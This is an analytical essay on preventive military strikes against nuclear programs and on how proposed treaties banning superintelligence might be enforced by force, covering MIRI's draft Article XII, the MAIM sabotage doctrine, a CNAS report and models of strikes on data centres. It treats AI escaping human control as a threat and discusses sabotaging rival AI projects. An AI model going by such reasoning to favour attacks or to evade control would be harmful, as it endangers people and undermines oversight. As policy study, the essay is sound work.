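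He was right to doubt the intelligence. American analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, and mistakenly thought they had found the reactor for it at Baotou. China was instead enriching uranium at Lanzhou. Johnson had said the Lanzhou plant might be impossible to complete, but it had produced its first weapons-grade material in January 1964. He thought Baotou was the only site that Taiwanese saboteurs might be able to destroy, so the most practical plan could have succeeded and still hardly delayed the bomb.

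On 15 September 1964, seven weeks before the presidential election, President Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided that they would rather let China test a nuclear weapon than take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action", and Johnson agreed. They still wanted to approach Moscow again about joint action, but ten days later the Soviet ambassador told national security adviser McGeorge Bundy, in effect, that he took a Chinese bomb for granted. China tested one on 16 October.

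### China after its first test

Five years later the Soviet Union was the one looking for a partner. Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River in March 1969. That August a Soviet diplomat in Washington, Boris Davydov, asked a State Department official over lunch how the United States would react if Moscow destroyed China's nuclear facilities.

In 1969 the Soviet Union considered attacking China's nuclear sites seriously enough to ask how the United States would react. It shared a long border with China and had the bombers and missiles to carry out an attack. But China had already tested a hydrogen bomb and had a small number of weapons that might reach Soviet territory. Even without those weapons, a war could have tied down Soviet armies for years. The Nixon administration had begun to see China as a useful counterweight to Moscow, and it publicly opposed an attack.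 In September the Soviet premier met his Chinese counterpart, Zhou Enlai, at Beijing airport, and border talks began the following month.

Fuhrmann counts this as a serious plan. It may also have been partly a bluff to get China to negotiate, in which case the threat succeeded without an attack. Either way, in 1969 the United States refused the kind of cooperation it had sought in 1963, because its view of who threatened it had changed.

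### Pakistan's enrichment plant

Pakistan enriched its uranium at Kahuta, near Islamabad. Much of the program depended on that plant, as Iraq's had on Osirak, and Pakistan bordered India. According to Fuhrmann, Indian Prime Minister Indira Gandhi pursued a joint attack with Israel in 1982 and 1984, and her son Rajiv did so again in 1986–87. Indira approved a plan, then called it off at the last minute.

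Israel had bombed Osirak the year before the first of these plans, but Kahuta was much farther away, and India's help would have made an attack far easier. India, as Pakistan's neighbor, had to consider how Pakistan would respond. Pakistani officials considered striking Indian nuclear installations during the 1984 crisis, and Fuhrmann thinks an Indian raid might well have led to war. Indian officials also feared that other governments would condemn India as they had condemned Israel in 1981.

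The United States could also have reached Kahuta, and Bélanger records an American plan from 1979. But the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan at the end of that year, and the United States then needed Pakistan as an ally to get weapons to the Afghan resistance.

In December 1988, India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they have exchanged lists of those facilities every January since 1992. The agreement did not stop Pakistan's program, and both countries tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

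### North Korea in 1994

When inspectors found irregularities in its nuclear accounts, North Korea responded by announcing that it would leave the NPT. In 1994 it began unloading fuel containing enough plutonium for several bombs from its reactor at Yongbyon. The American defence secretary, William Perry, later wrote that he and his colleagues had been "prepared to risk a war to stop it".

The Yongbyon reactor was easy enough to hit, but a strike risked retaliation against Seoul, which lies within range of North Korean artillery. American commanders estimated that a war could cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in its first 90 days, excluding civilians. South Korea had considered raiding Yongbyon in 1991, but Kim Young-sam, its president in 1994, later said he had opposed an American strike that year because his country would have suffered most of the retaliation.

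Former president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang that June and came back with the outline of a deal. Under the Agreed Framework, signed in October, North Korea froze the reactor in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two reactors less suited to making bomb material. The freeze lasted eight years, slightly longer than the five to seven years that Eisenstadt estimates for replacing a bombed reactor. During the freeze, North Korea secretly explored uranium enrichment. The deal collapsed in 2002, and the country tested its first bomb in 2006.

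| Target | Willing | Able | What stopped an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1963–64 | Taiwan; Kennedy and some advisers | United States | No Soviet partner; risk of escalation; poor intelligence; a view that the danger was bearable |
| China, 1969 | Soviet Union, perhaps | Soviet Union | Chinese nuclear weapons; a long war; American opposition; border talks |
| Pakistan, 1982–87 | India and Israel | India; Israel with help | Fear of war and condemnation |
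| North Korea, 1994 | Some American officials | United States | Danger to South Korea; South Korean opposition; a negotiated freeze |

Only China in 1969 had a usable nuclear arsenal. In the other three cases, no state attacked even though the target had no nuclear weapons it could rely on.

### When a lone striker appears

These cases suggest that a state will strike alone if it believes that it alone is threatened, can reach the target and expects to be able to withstand the retaliation. These three factors correspond, respectively, to the value of a year, the expected delay and the cost in the strike condition.

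A state is singly threatened if it expects the weapon to be aimed mainly at itself, so that it cannot count on anyone else to care as much. Israel saw Iraq's program this way. The United States did not see China's this way, since China could not reach American cities in 1964, and that made it easier for Robert Johnson to argue for patience. A state might also feel threatened but be unable to reach the target. Fuhrmann's example is Zambia, which could have done little about a South African bomb in the 1970s. The Soviet Union was more capable, but it still asked for American help when it considered attacking a South African enrichment plant, and the United States did not take up the idea.

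India felt threatened and could reach Kahuta, but it did not meet the third condition. Israel met all three in 1981, when Iraq was tied down in a war with Iran, and in 2007, when Syria was weak and preferred to keep quiet.

The third condition also helps explain the timing of the attack on Iran. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said in 2012 that "none of us can afford to wait much longer", yet Israel waited another thirteen years. By early 2025, according to Eisenstadt, Israel had destroyed most of the missiles that Hezbollah held ready for such a war, knocked out Iran's long-range air defences and damaged its missile factories. Advances in Iran's program also gave Israel more reason to hurry, but an attack had become much less dangerous for Israel than in 2012.

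A government can also lower the risk of retaliation by hiding its role in an attack, as Kennedy hoped to do with his anonymous airplane. Horschig (2024), in *Reinforcing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, counts 70 attacks on nuclear programs since 1942. The total is far higher than the 16 in Fuhrmann and Kreps's 2011 study because it includes sabotage, cyberattacks and assassinations, which were the most common method. Some programs that no air force bombed have therefore still been attacked.

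The three conditions come from the same few cases they explain, so their good fit proves little. They also don't rule out a role for persuasion. Bélanger argues that American officials who oppose a strike point to the target's past restraint, and that a strike becomes much less likely if they convince their colleagues. This describes Robert Johnson's part in the debate over China well. It fits the 1994 North Korean case less well, because North Korea had little reputation for restraint, and the guns facing Seoul are a simpler explanation for why the United States did not strike.

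### Strikes on the weak

A violator that frightens its neighbours can often hurt them, so the stronger it is, the more a striker gains by stopping it and the more it loses by trying. Suppose a violator's strength runs from 1 to 5. The striker gains 4 units for each point of the violator's strength if it stops the violator. It loses 2 units plus the square of that strength if it strikes, because a stronger state has more ways to retaliate and can do more damage with each.

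| Violator's strength | Gain from stopping it | Cost of a strike | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | +2 |
| 3 | 12 | 11 | +1 |
| 4 | 16 | 18 | −2 |
| 5 | 20 | 27 | −7 |

The striker attacks the three weaker violators and spares the two it would most like to stop. This result assumes that as violators get stronger, the harm the striker risks grows faster than the benefit of stopping them. That will not hold everywhere, but it is a reasonable guess where retaliation could destroy a city.

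Research on preventive conflict in general points the same way. According to *Replication Data for: Unfair fights*, preventive conflict is more likely when the two sides start out more unequal. A rising state that is about to catch up with its rival is a less likely target than theorists have long assumed, because by then it can fight back.

States that enforce a rule by striking alone attack weak violators and spare those that are strong or have strong allies. Pakistan was safer once Washington needed it, and North Korea had a treaty with China as well as its own artillery. This kind of enforcement constrains Syria more than North Korea, even though only North Korea got the bomb.

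Joint enforcement also favours strong states, because of the Security Council veto, but sanctions can reach some states that nobody dares to bomb. The Council imposed sanctions on North Korea within a week of its first nuclear test in 2006. They did not make North Korea disarm, but they penalised a violator that no state had attacked.

### Whether strikes deter other programs

Even selective strikes may deter other governments from starting weapons programs, as defenders of Israel's raids argue. Evidence of this is hard to find because programs that never started leave no physical traces and usually no documents.

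Iran offers some evidence. Eisenstadt writes that it abandoned its crash weapons program some time after 2003, once an opposition group had exposed the program and the American invasion of Iraq had made Iran's leaders fear they would be next. But few treaties could rely on a war to overthrow a government as a penalty. The invasion also removed Saddam Hussein, whose war against Iran in the 1980s had been one of Iran's best reasons for wanting a bomb.

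Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation Appendix*, classify states that might want nuclear weapons by the threats they face, their strength relative to their adversaries and the protection they get from allies. They argue that a weak state without a powerful protector seldom gets the bomb, because its adversaries can credibly threaten to attack first. If they are right, the threat of a strike prevents more programs than the short list of actual strikes suggests, but it does so among the same weak states that strikers are willing to bomb.

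The political scientist Kaplow found that, between 1968 and 2010, members of the non-proliferation regime were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons when there had been more violations in recent years. We would expect this if governments watch whether others get away with cheating. But the finding doesn't cover how anyone responded to the violations, so it cannot show that bombing one violator discourages the next.

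Syria is the clearest evidence against the claim that preventive strikes deter other states. It built Al Kibar about twenty years after the Osirak raid, within reach of the same air force, even though Begin had publicly promised to repeat the raid. Syria seems to have learned from Osirak to hide its reactor.

A government that fears a strike can also protect itself before starting a weapons program. Suppose a bomb is worth 30 units to it, an attack would end the program and leave it 60 units worse off, and the chance of an attack is 40%. Starting is then worth 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 60 = −6, so it does not start. If it can first use 10 units to acquire missiles, dig tunnels or win the support of a great power, and this cuts the chance of an attack to 5%, starting is worth 0.95 × 30 − 0.05 × 60 − 10 = 15.5. The threat of a strike therefore deters a government if it has no way to get this protection,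 but otherwise gives it a reason to get protection first.

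## What proposals for AI treaties say about who would use force

In late 2026 no treaty limits frontier AI, the most capable systems that companies are building. Some governments have signed declarations on AI safety, but these set no penalties or common limits. The United States and China, which have the leading AI companies, have so far only agreed to talk. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, notes that the two countries' leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks.

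No government is yet bound by an AI treaty, but several authors have proposed who should use force against a government that broke one. Most of them want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to control it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that nobody knows how today. Companies train AI systems instead of writing them line by line, so they cannot set a system's goals directly, and a system able to overpower humanity would leave no chance to correct a mistake. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

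Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit. They want a treaty because they think one country's restraint would achieve little. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody stopped the rest, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. In their 2026 version, they add that tens of thousands of people had signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. People who think superintelligence is far off, or easier to control, see much less reason to enforce such a ban, let alone by force.

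### A call for airstrikes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called for an international moratorium on frontier AI in a 2023 article for TIME. He wrote that the signatories should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement violated it, and that they should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium.

*Refining MAIM*, a MIRI essay whose author does not speak for the institute, points out that this proposal assumes outsiders can detect a dangerous project in time and that destroying it would prevent superintelligence. Yudkowsky's sentence also does not specify which signatory would send the aircraft. A country that never joined the moratorium would have broken no promise, so the signatories would be imposing their rule on it by force.

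Under the earlier rule, a government should strike once the probability that a project is real exceeds W / (W + M), where *W* is the harm of a mistaken strike and *M* the harm of leaving a real project alone. A government that fears extinction might consider *M* 999 times as large as *W*, and would then strike once the probability passed 0.1%. But if the target has nuclear weapons, a mistaken strike could start a war that kills hundreds of millions of people. If *W* is a tenth of *M*, the government should wait until the probability passes 9%. Two people who both take extinction seriously can therefore disagree about an airstrike because they disagree about how bad the resulting war would be.

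### Article XII, clause by clause

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its website includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The drafters say that they are not policymakers or experts in international law and that the text is only an illustration. The draft bans training any AI system using more than 10^24 calculations. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

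A new agency would carry out inspections, much as the IAEA does. An Executive Council of 15 states would oversee it. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but no veto, so a majority could find any of them in violation. The Executive Council could demand more monitoring, require a state to give up its chips or call for sanctions, but it could only recommend the use of force.

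*Article XII* sets the rules on force. Its first paragraph declares that superintelligence anywhere threatens every party and describes force against it as self-defence, which may have to be "pre-emptive". Most such attacks would be preventive rather than pre-emptive in the usual sense, because they would target an unfinished system. A government that signed would accept in advance that these attacks are self-defence, an argument most international lawyers reject when the target is an unfinished reactor.

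The second paragraph lets a single party act without asking the Council. If there is "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else is working on superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or is about to start, "a State Party may undertake Protective Actions" that are necessary and proportionate. The article does not define credible evidence or name anyone to judge it beforehand.

The treaty's definitions make an accusation easier to prove, because under them any unauthorized training above the limits is presumed to be an attempt to build superintelligence. A state that launched a strike would have to show only that a project was too large. It would not have to show what the government meant to do with the project, which is what Israel and American intelligence agencies disagreed about in Iran's case in 2025. But the presumption would also cover modest projects. Scher and colleagues estimate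 that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 calculations to train, four times the limit.

Force is supposed to be a last resort. Trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council would normally come first, though the appeal would not have to succeed. A party may skip these steps in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". Parties could easily invoke that exception in most cases, since the first paragraph cites the speed of the danger as a reason to act early. Scher and colleagues acknowledge a concern that a country already holding the chips might build superintelligence quickly, leaving others little time to stop it.

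The third paragraph permits measures ranging from cyber sabotage and chip seizures to military attack. Under the fourth, the striker must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", so the striker decides how much harm its mission requires. The fifth forbids using a protective action as a pretext for taking territory or resources or overthrowing a government, which would have ruled out much of the 2026 war on Iran.

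The sixth paragraph requires the striker to publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping as soon as security permits. This would prevent the kind of silence that followed the raid on Al Kibar, but the striker does not have to publish its evidence. Under the seventh paragraph, the action ends when the agency certifies that the forbidden work has stopped, when the target verifiably surrenders or loses its chips, or when the striker itself decides that the threat has abated.

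The eighth paragraph forbids other parties from responding to a "measured" protective action with reprisals or sanctions, or from treating it as aggression. A country outside the treaty would still be free to retaliate, and in practice a party that had already broken its promise not to build superintelligence would be too.

The Council has a formal role only after the attack. The ninth paragraph requires it to review each action and report to all the parties. If it finds that the attack was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can respond with the measures available against any violator, such as sanctions or the loss of AI chips. The draft does not require the attacker to compensate anyone.

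### Permission without a duty

This treaty would come close to legalising a strike by one party, acting alone, against another. It could not do the same for an attack on a country that never signed, because a treaty binds only the states that accept it. Article 103 of the UN Charter also makes a state's duties under the Charter prevail over its duties under any other treaty, so the Charter's ban on force would still apply unless the self-defence argument held.

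The promise not to retaliate reduces what a state loses by striking. In the earlier example, a strike had a 0.8 chance of causing a three-year delay, and the attacker lost 6 units by striking. If 3 of those units came from sanctions and trade cuts that the treaty now forbids, the attacker would lose only 3. A state that values each year of delay at 1.5 units expects to gain 0.8 × 3 × 1.5 = 3.6 units, so it would strike under the treaty but not without it.

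If five states are in this position, they face a volunteer's dilemma. In the mixed equilibrium, the chance that nobody acts is

(3/3.6)^(5/4) = 80%

The treaty has raised the chance of enforcement from zero to only 20%. It has also made mistakes more likely, because a government that overestimates the danger has less to lose by striking and needs nobody's consent.

No clause in the draft treaty obliges any party to act. Article I comes closest, with a duty to "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures against development in countries outside the treaty, but a government can comply by doing nothing. The parties would fund the inspection agency through dues, as IAEA members do, which solves the free-rider problem for inspections. The draft has no fund to share the cost of a protective action, so the other parties could still leave that cost to whichever state enforces the treaty.

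If the drafters are right about the danger, they can reasonably answer that a state facing extinction doesn't need a legal duty to defend itself. If the harm to each of ten states from striking is only a thousandth of the harm it avoids, the same formula gives a chance of about 1 in 2,000 that nobody acts. But this answer works only if governments share the drafters' fear, and Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. Fear strong enough to make enforcement almost certain would also lower the probability of danger at which a government thought it should strike, so a state might attack on very little evidence.

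### A version led by two governments

Scher and colleagues' agreement, which they first published in November 2025, keeps Article XII almost word for word. They changed the institutions around it.

| | Draft published with the book | MIRI's November 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | 15 states: the Security Council's five permanent members and ten elected states | The United States and China at first; others may join |
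| Vote needed for an inspection on suspicion | Majority | Consensus |
| Who may take protective actions | Any party | Any party |
| Who must take them | Nobody | Nobody |
| Who reviews them afterwards | The Council, which reports to all parties | The Council |
| Who changes the treaty | All parties | The Council, by consensus |

Scher and colleagues chose a small Council because the United States and China have the most power over AI, and because an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer governments have to approve the changes. But when two members decide by consensus, each has a veto. Inspectors could not visit a suspicious site in either country without that country's consent. If findings of violation also require consensus, the Council could not condemn either country for secretly training a forbidden system, or for attacking another country without good reason, unless that country voted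 against itself.

The agreement would thus bring back the veto that has stalled enforcement against Iran, and give it to the two countries most able to build superintelligence. Because a veto makes it harder for the Council to act, the agreement would depend more on the clause that lets one party act alone.

The two governments would also have the best evidence. Each would run its own verification effort, and the agreement's technical body would have to pass everything it learned to both, unfiltered. In 2007 American and Israeli intelligence withheld what they knew about Al Kibar from the IAEA, whereas this agreement would require inspectors to inform the leading governments. Other parties could also use force but would have no equal right to the information.

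An accused party would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. Scher and colleagues hope this is fast enough for parties to wait for a ruling before they use force. They add that no agreement can stop a party from doing what it considers necessary for its own security. On that view, a government that strikes alone would have done so without Article XII, and the article sets out what it may attack and when it must stop.

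The proposal gives two reasons for stating the threat of force explicitly when similar agreements leave it unsaid. The first is that the threat is essential to the agreement and will deter more if every government knows about it. The second is that explicit rules can limit the use of force. The argument has some merit, since the NPT never authorized a strike and Israel attacked anyway, without having to publish a statement or submit to a review. But a government that wants to attack for other reasons would gain a ready-made legal argument, and would face a review only after the attack.

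### The precedents they chose

In their notes on Article XII, Scher and colleagues list earlier actions against dangerous technologies. They cite Chapter VII of the UN Charter, under which the Security Council can authorize force, and the Council's sanctions on Iran. They also cite Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly built by the United States and Israel, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2010. Their military examples are the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025 and Operation Desert Fox, the bombing of Iraq in December 1998 after it obstructed UN weapons inspectors. They do not mention Osirak or Al Kibar.

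The list shows that states sometimes act in this way, but it is little help in judging whether they should. Chapter VII is a precedent for joint enforcement because the Security Council makes the decision, whereas Article XII lets any single party make it. The notes do not discuss the aftermath of the June 2025 strikes, in which inspectors lost track of Iran's highly enriched uranium.

Desert Fox had a similar result. UN inspectors left Iraq just before the bombing and did not return until November 2002. In the meantime, other governments knew less about Iraq's weapons, and this lack of knowledge gave rise to the false accusation that led to the 2003 invasion. Both cases are warnings as well as precedents for an agreement that relies as heavily on inspection as this one.

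Scher and colleagues acknowledge other disadvantages in the 2026 version. They write that their agreement would give up useful AI, end the American lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors, hurt industry and financial markets, and create some openings for authoritarian rule, but they think racing towards superintelligence is worse. They do not list a mistaken attack among these disadvantages, though they warn in the notes to Article XII that a party might abuse the clause.

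### Sabotage without a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence that does not rely on an agreement. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Under their proposal, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. They model it on nuclear deterrence, in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return.

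The argument rests on self-interest. If one country builds superintelligence and loses control of it, every other country is in danger, and if it keeps control, it may be able to dominate them. Its rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project even if they doubt that AI could escape human control, have no treaty authorizing them, and feel no duty to the rest of the world. States with no means of sabotage would free ride, but that would not matter as long as one capable rival felt threatened enough to act.

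The proposed attacks escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and then to physical attacks on data centres. The most severe options include attacks on targets unrelated to AI. A government can start with covert sabotage and give its rival a chance to stop before escalating.

The MIRI essay agrees with *Superintelligence Strategy* that states will not sit idle while a rival builds superintelligence, but argues that the threat of attack would not work as the paper describes. Its main objection is that the paper does not precisely define the red line, the act that triggers an attack. Hendrycks later suggested drawing it at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. He thought that this would take months and that rivals could detect and disrupt it. The essay replies that it might happen faster, and that waiting until then leaves almost no room for error. AI companies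 also automate their research gradually, so a rival could always automate a little more without giving anyone a clear reason to attack.

Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. The essay points out that this is circular, because a government cannot credibly threaten to punish something it cannot see, and it would need the inspections to see it.

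The essay also questions whether the threat of delay is enough to deter a government when the prize is world dominance. Suppose a government values winning the race at 1,000 units and thinks it has a 50% chance. Sabotage would cut that chance to 30% and destroy equipment worth 50 units. The government would still expect to gain 0.3 × 1,000 − 50 = 250 units by continuing, so it would continue. To deter it, sabotage would have to cut its chance of winning below 5%. A rival that could not do that much damage to the project would have to threaten the country's other assets, which is much more likely to lead to war. The essay reports that in exercises its author has seen, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other, and both carried on more slowly.

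The essay concedes that cautious leaders might still be unwilling to risk a huge investment. But it also questions why, if states already have this incentive, nobody has seen them sabotage AI projects or threaten to, apart from restricting exports. They may be doing it in secret, or they may not yet believe that a rival is close. The essay suggests drawing the line earlier, at chip factories or large concentrations of chips, which outsiders can count. That brings the proposal close to the limits in the two draft treaties, but without an agreement setting out for each side where the line is.

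### An exercise and its headlines

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* on 27 August 2026. Stokes worked on national security in the Obama administration. The report defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that reaches human performance on a wide variety of tasks. It assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, without predicting when it will arrive, and examines how that would affect relations between the United States and China.

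Stokes's CNAS report (2025) makes nine recommendations. One is that the United States hold a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Another is that it prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first. A third is that it create diplomatic channels on AI with allies and with China. These are Stokes's own views, since CNAS takes no institutional positions.

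The body of the report discusses force. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes a passage on how a country that had fallen behind might sabotage the leading country's systems, and another suggesting that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". A French article, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes Stokes as calling one option, apparently military strikes, the most dangerous and the most likely to lead to war.

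At an online event a week after publication, Stokes went further than the recommendation for an exercise on whether the United States should ever intervene. He wanted agencies such as the Department of Defense to begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such actions, according to a South China Morning Post report reproduced by ludditus in *Quick Luddite Notes*. That assessment would start preparing the case for intervention. It might also restrain officials if they set a high standard of proof before a crisis and then kept to it.

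OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, went further by presenting an exercise as a proposal from the whole institution. The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) also wrote that an American think tank had proposed attacking Chinese data centres, and called the idea extremely reckless. It said Stokes was using a technology that does not yet exist to justify attacking civilian infrastructure, and that this would push a technological rivalry towards open war.

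The second objection applies even to the milder recommendation, because Chinese officials who hear of the exercise may prepare for an attack. But governments study many attacks they never carry out. Robert Johnson's 1964 study of China's nuclear program was a similar exercise, and it gave American officials reasons not to strike.

Unlike the draft treaties, Stokes's exercise would not enforce a common rule. American companies are also trying to build AGI, and the report does not propose that they stop. A state that complies with a treaty gets some protection from attack, but China could avoid this kind of American intervention only by giving up AGI while the United States went on developing it.

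## Whether one willing state could enforce an AI treaty

An AI treaty that relied on one state to enforce it by force would need a state whose own interests happened to match the treaty's rules, as Israel's interests matched nonproliferation rules when it bombed a reactor that Syria had hidden from inspectors. Whether any state would carry out such a strike depends first on what it fears.

### Dominance and loss of control

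If a state kept control of superintelligence and used it to dominate others, its closest rivals would lose the most. If nobody could control the system, everyone would be in danger, including the people who built it.

Suppose any one of five states could stop a treaty violator, but would lose 6 units by doing so. If the danger is that the violator will dominate other states, its main rival would gain 12 units from seeing it stopped and the other four would gain 2 each. The rival knows that nobody else will act, so it strikes. If the danger is loss of control over AI, all five would gain 12 units whoever acted, so each has a reason to wait for another. In the mixed equilibrium, nobody acts 42% of the time (0.5^(5/4)). The violator is therefore more likely to go unstopped when the danger is loss of control, even though the total harm is three times as large (60 units against 20).

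Governments disagree about how likely losing control of AI is, so some would fear it more than others. The most alarmed government would probably act first, and the unilateralist's curse suggests it might also be the most mistaken. But a government that comes to share this fear has a reason to halt its own project, so good evidence of the danger might persuade some violators to comply without any punishment.

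Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organization, have studied when fear of a rival's AI might lead to war. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables in their framework: how leaders expect power to shift, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The first three correspond roughly to the terms of the strike condition. The fourth matters because a government that expects to fight anyway gives up less by fighting now.

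Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, and found that a state was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both findings. The second is a problem for a treaty that bans superintelligence, because the state with the monopoly might well be the violator, and it would be attacking the states that were catching up.

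### Telling forbidden training from ordinary computing

Making material for a nuclear weapon takes unusual equipment, and work with uranium leaves traces that inspectors can find years later, as they did in Syria and Iran. *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, points out that AGI needs computing power, electricity and expertise, which dozens of facilities around the world already have.

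| | Nuclear program | AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Essential equipment | Reactors or centrifuges, with few other uses | Chips that also run ordinary businesses |
| What the work produces | Uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can weigh and seal | Weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, which anyone who has them can copy |
| Outward signs | Radiation, uranium particles, special buildings | Heavy use of electricity and large purchases of chips, as at any big data centre |
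| Recovery from an attack | Years to replace a reactor; months to restart some centrifuges | Other data centres can take over, and better methods make up for lost chips |

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who study arms control, place AI in a "dead zone" for treaties in an essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). The IAEA can inspect a power reactor without learning much about a country's non-nuclear weapons, but inspecting an advanced AI system might reveal its algorithms, training data and military uses. A state that was complying with a treaty could refuse such an inspection to protect those secrets, so a refusal would be weak evidence of a violation.

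Suppose a country has 200 large data centres and uses two of them for forbidden training. A foreign intelligence agency recognizes forbidden training nine times in ten, but also raises a false alarm at 5% of the lawful centres. On average it will flag 1.8 centres that are breaking the treaty and 9.9 lawful ones, so a flagged centre has a 15% chance of being used for forbidden training. Now suppose the agency examines 20 suspicious buildings, two of which contain reactors. It recognizes reactors equally often, but raises a false alarm at only 1% of the other buildings. A building it flags has a 91% chance of containing a reactor. A government that needed to be 75% sure could attack the flagged building but not the flagged data centre. A government satisfied with 10% could attack both, and about 85% of the data centres it attacked would be lawful.

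A treaty could improve these odds. The draft treaties would require owners to declare any large group of chips, so a state considering a strike would need to establish only that a site was undeclared, not what was running inside it. If this cut false alarms from 5% to 0.5%, there would be a 65% chance that a flagged centre was violating the treaty. But the improvement depends on inspections, and a strike may well end them, as the attacks on Iran did.

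Whether one willing state could enforce an AI treaty also depends on whether forbidden projects stay large. As methods improve, developers need fewer chips for the same result, so a forbidden project might eventually fit into a site small enough to escape the rules on declaring chips.

A state considering a strike would also have to decide how far a rival's AI project may go before it attacks. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI could ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because he sees no obvious threshold. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, replies that a vague line can still deter. For example, Russia does not know exactly what one of its jets would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, yet it is more careful than it would be if NATO never fired. This is a fair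 point about deterring a rival, but it helps less with enforcing a treaty, because the other parties need to know whether the state under attack broke the rule.

### What a strike would delay

A large data centre is hard to hide and easy to damage. In March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The centres were commercial and the attack was not meant to limit AI, but it confirmed that a state does not have to be a great power to hit such buildings.

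If a violator has finished training a system, it can keep copies of the weights elsewhere, so destroying the data centre limits how many copies can run at once but does not eliminate the system. If training is still under way, the delay from a strike depends partly on how fast the violator's methods improve, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that the computation needed falls about sixfold a year.

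Suppose a strike leaves the violator with 10% of its computing power. After *t* years of better methods, the remaining chips can do 0.1 × 6^t times as much as the original stock could on the day of the strike. They have made up the loss when

0.1 × 6^t = 1, so t = ln(10)/ln(6) = 1.3 years

even if the violator has not replaced a single chip. This is also the delay as compared with no strike. Without the attack, the project would have had ten times as much to work with at every later date, and would have reached any given goal 1.3 years sooner.

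| Computing power left after the strike | Methods improve 6-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4 years | 0.6 years | 1.7 years |
| 10% | 1.3 years | 2.1 years | 5.7 years |
| 1% | 2.6 years | 4.2 years | 11.4 years |

The 1.3-year figure depends on research continuing at the same speed with a tenth of the chips. That is doubtful, because researchers need chips to test new methods. A project that had lost most of its chips would probably improve its methods more slowly unless it could copy other people's.

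Rebuilding shortens the delay. If the violator doubles its stock of chips every year, whether or not it is struck, its total capacity grows twelvefold a year and the delay falls to 0.9 years. The delay is shorter still if the violator hurries to replace what it lost.

A treaty that halted research would slow improvement for everyone, including a violator that relied on published work. If methods improved only 1.5-fold a year, the same strike would delay the violator by 5.7 years. If they improved sixfold a year, the striker would have to leave the violator with about one chip in 26,000 to cause the same delay. Slowing research can therefore do far more than destroying a few more data centres, but a lone striker cannot stop research in every other country, because that requires many governments to enforce the ban at home.

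In the earlier example, a state valued each year of delay at 5 units, had a 0.8 chance of success and lost 6 units by striking. A delay of 1.3 years would bring it 0.8 × 1.3 × 5 = 5.2 units, so it would not strike.

### Withholding chips before bombing them

Governments can also refuse to sell a violator new chips and impose other sanctions before they consider force. If they are wrong about the violation, they can lift the restrictions, and nobody will have died in an attack.

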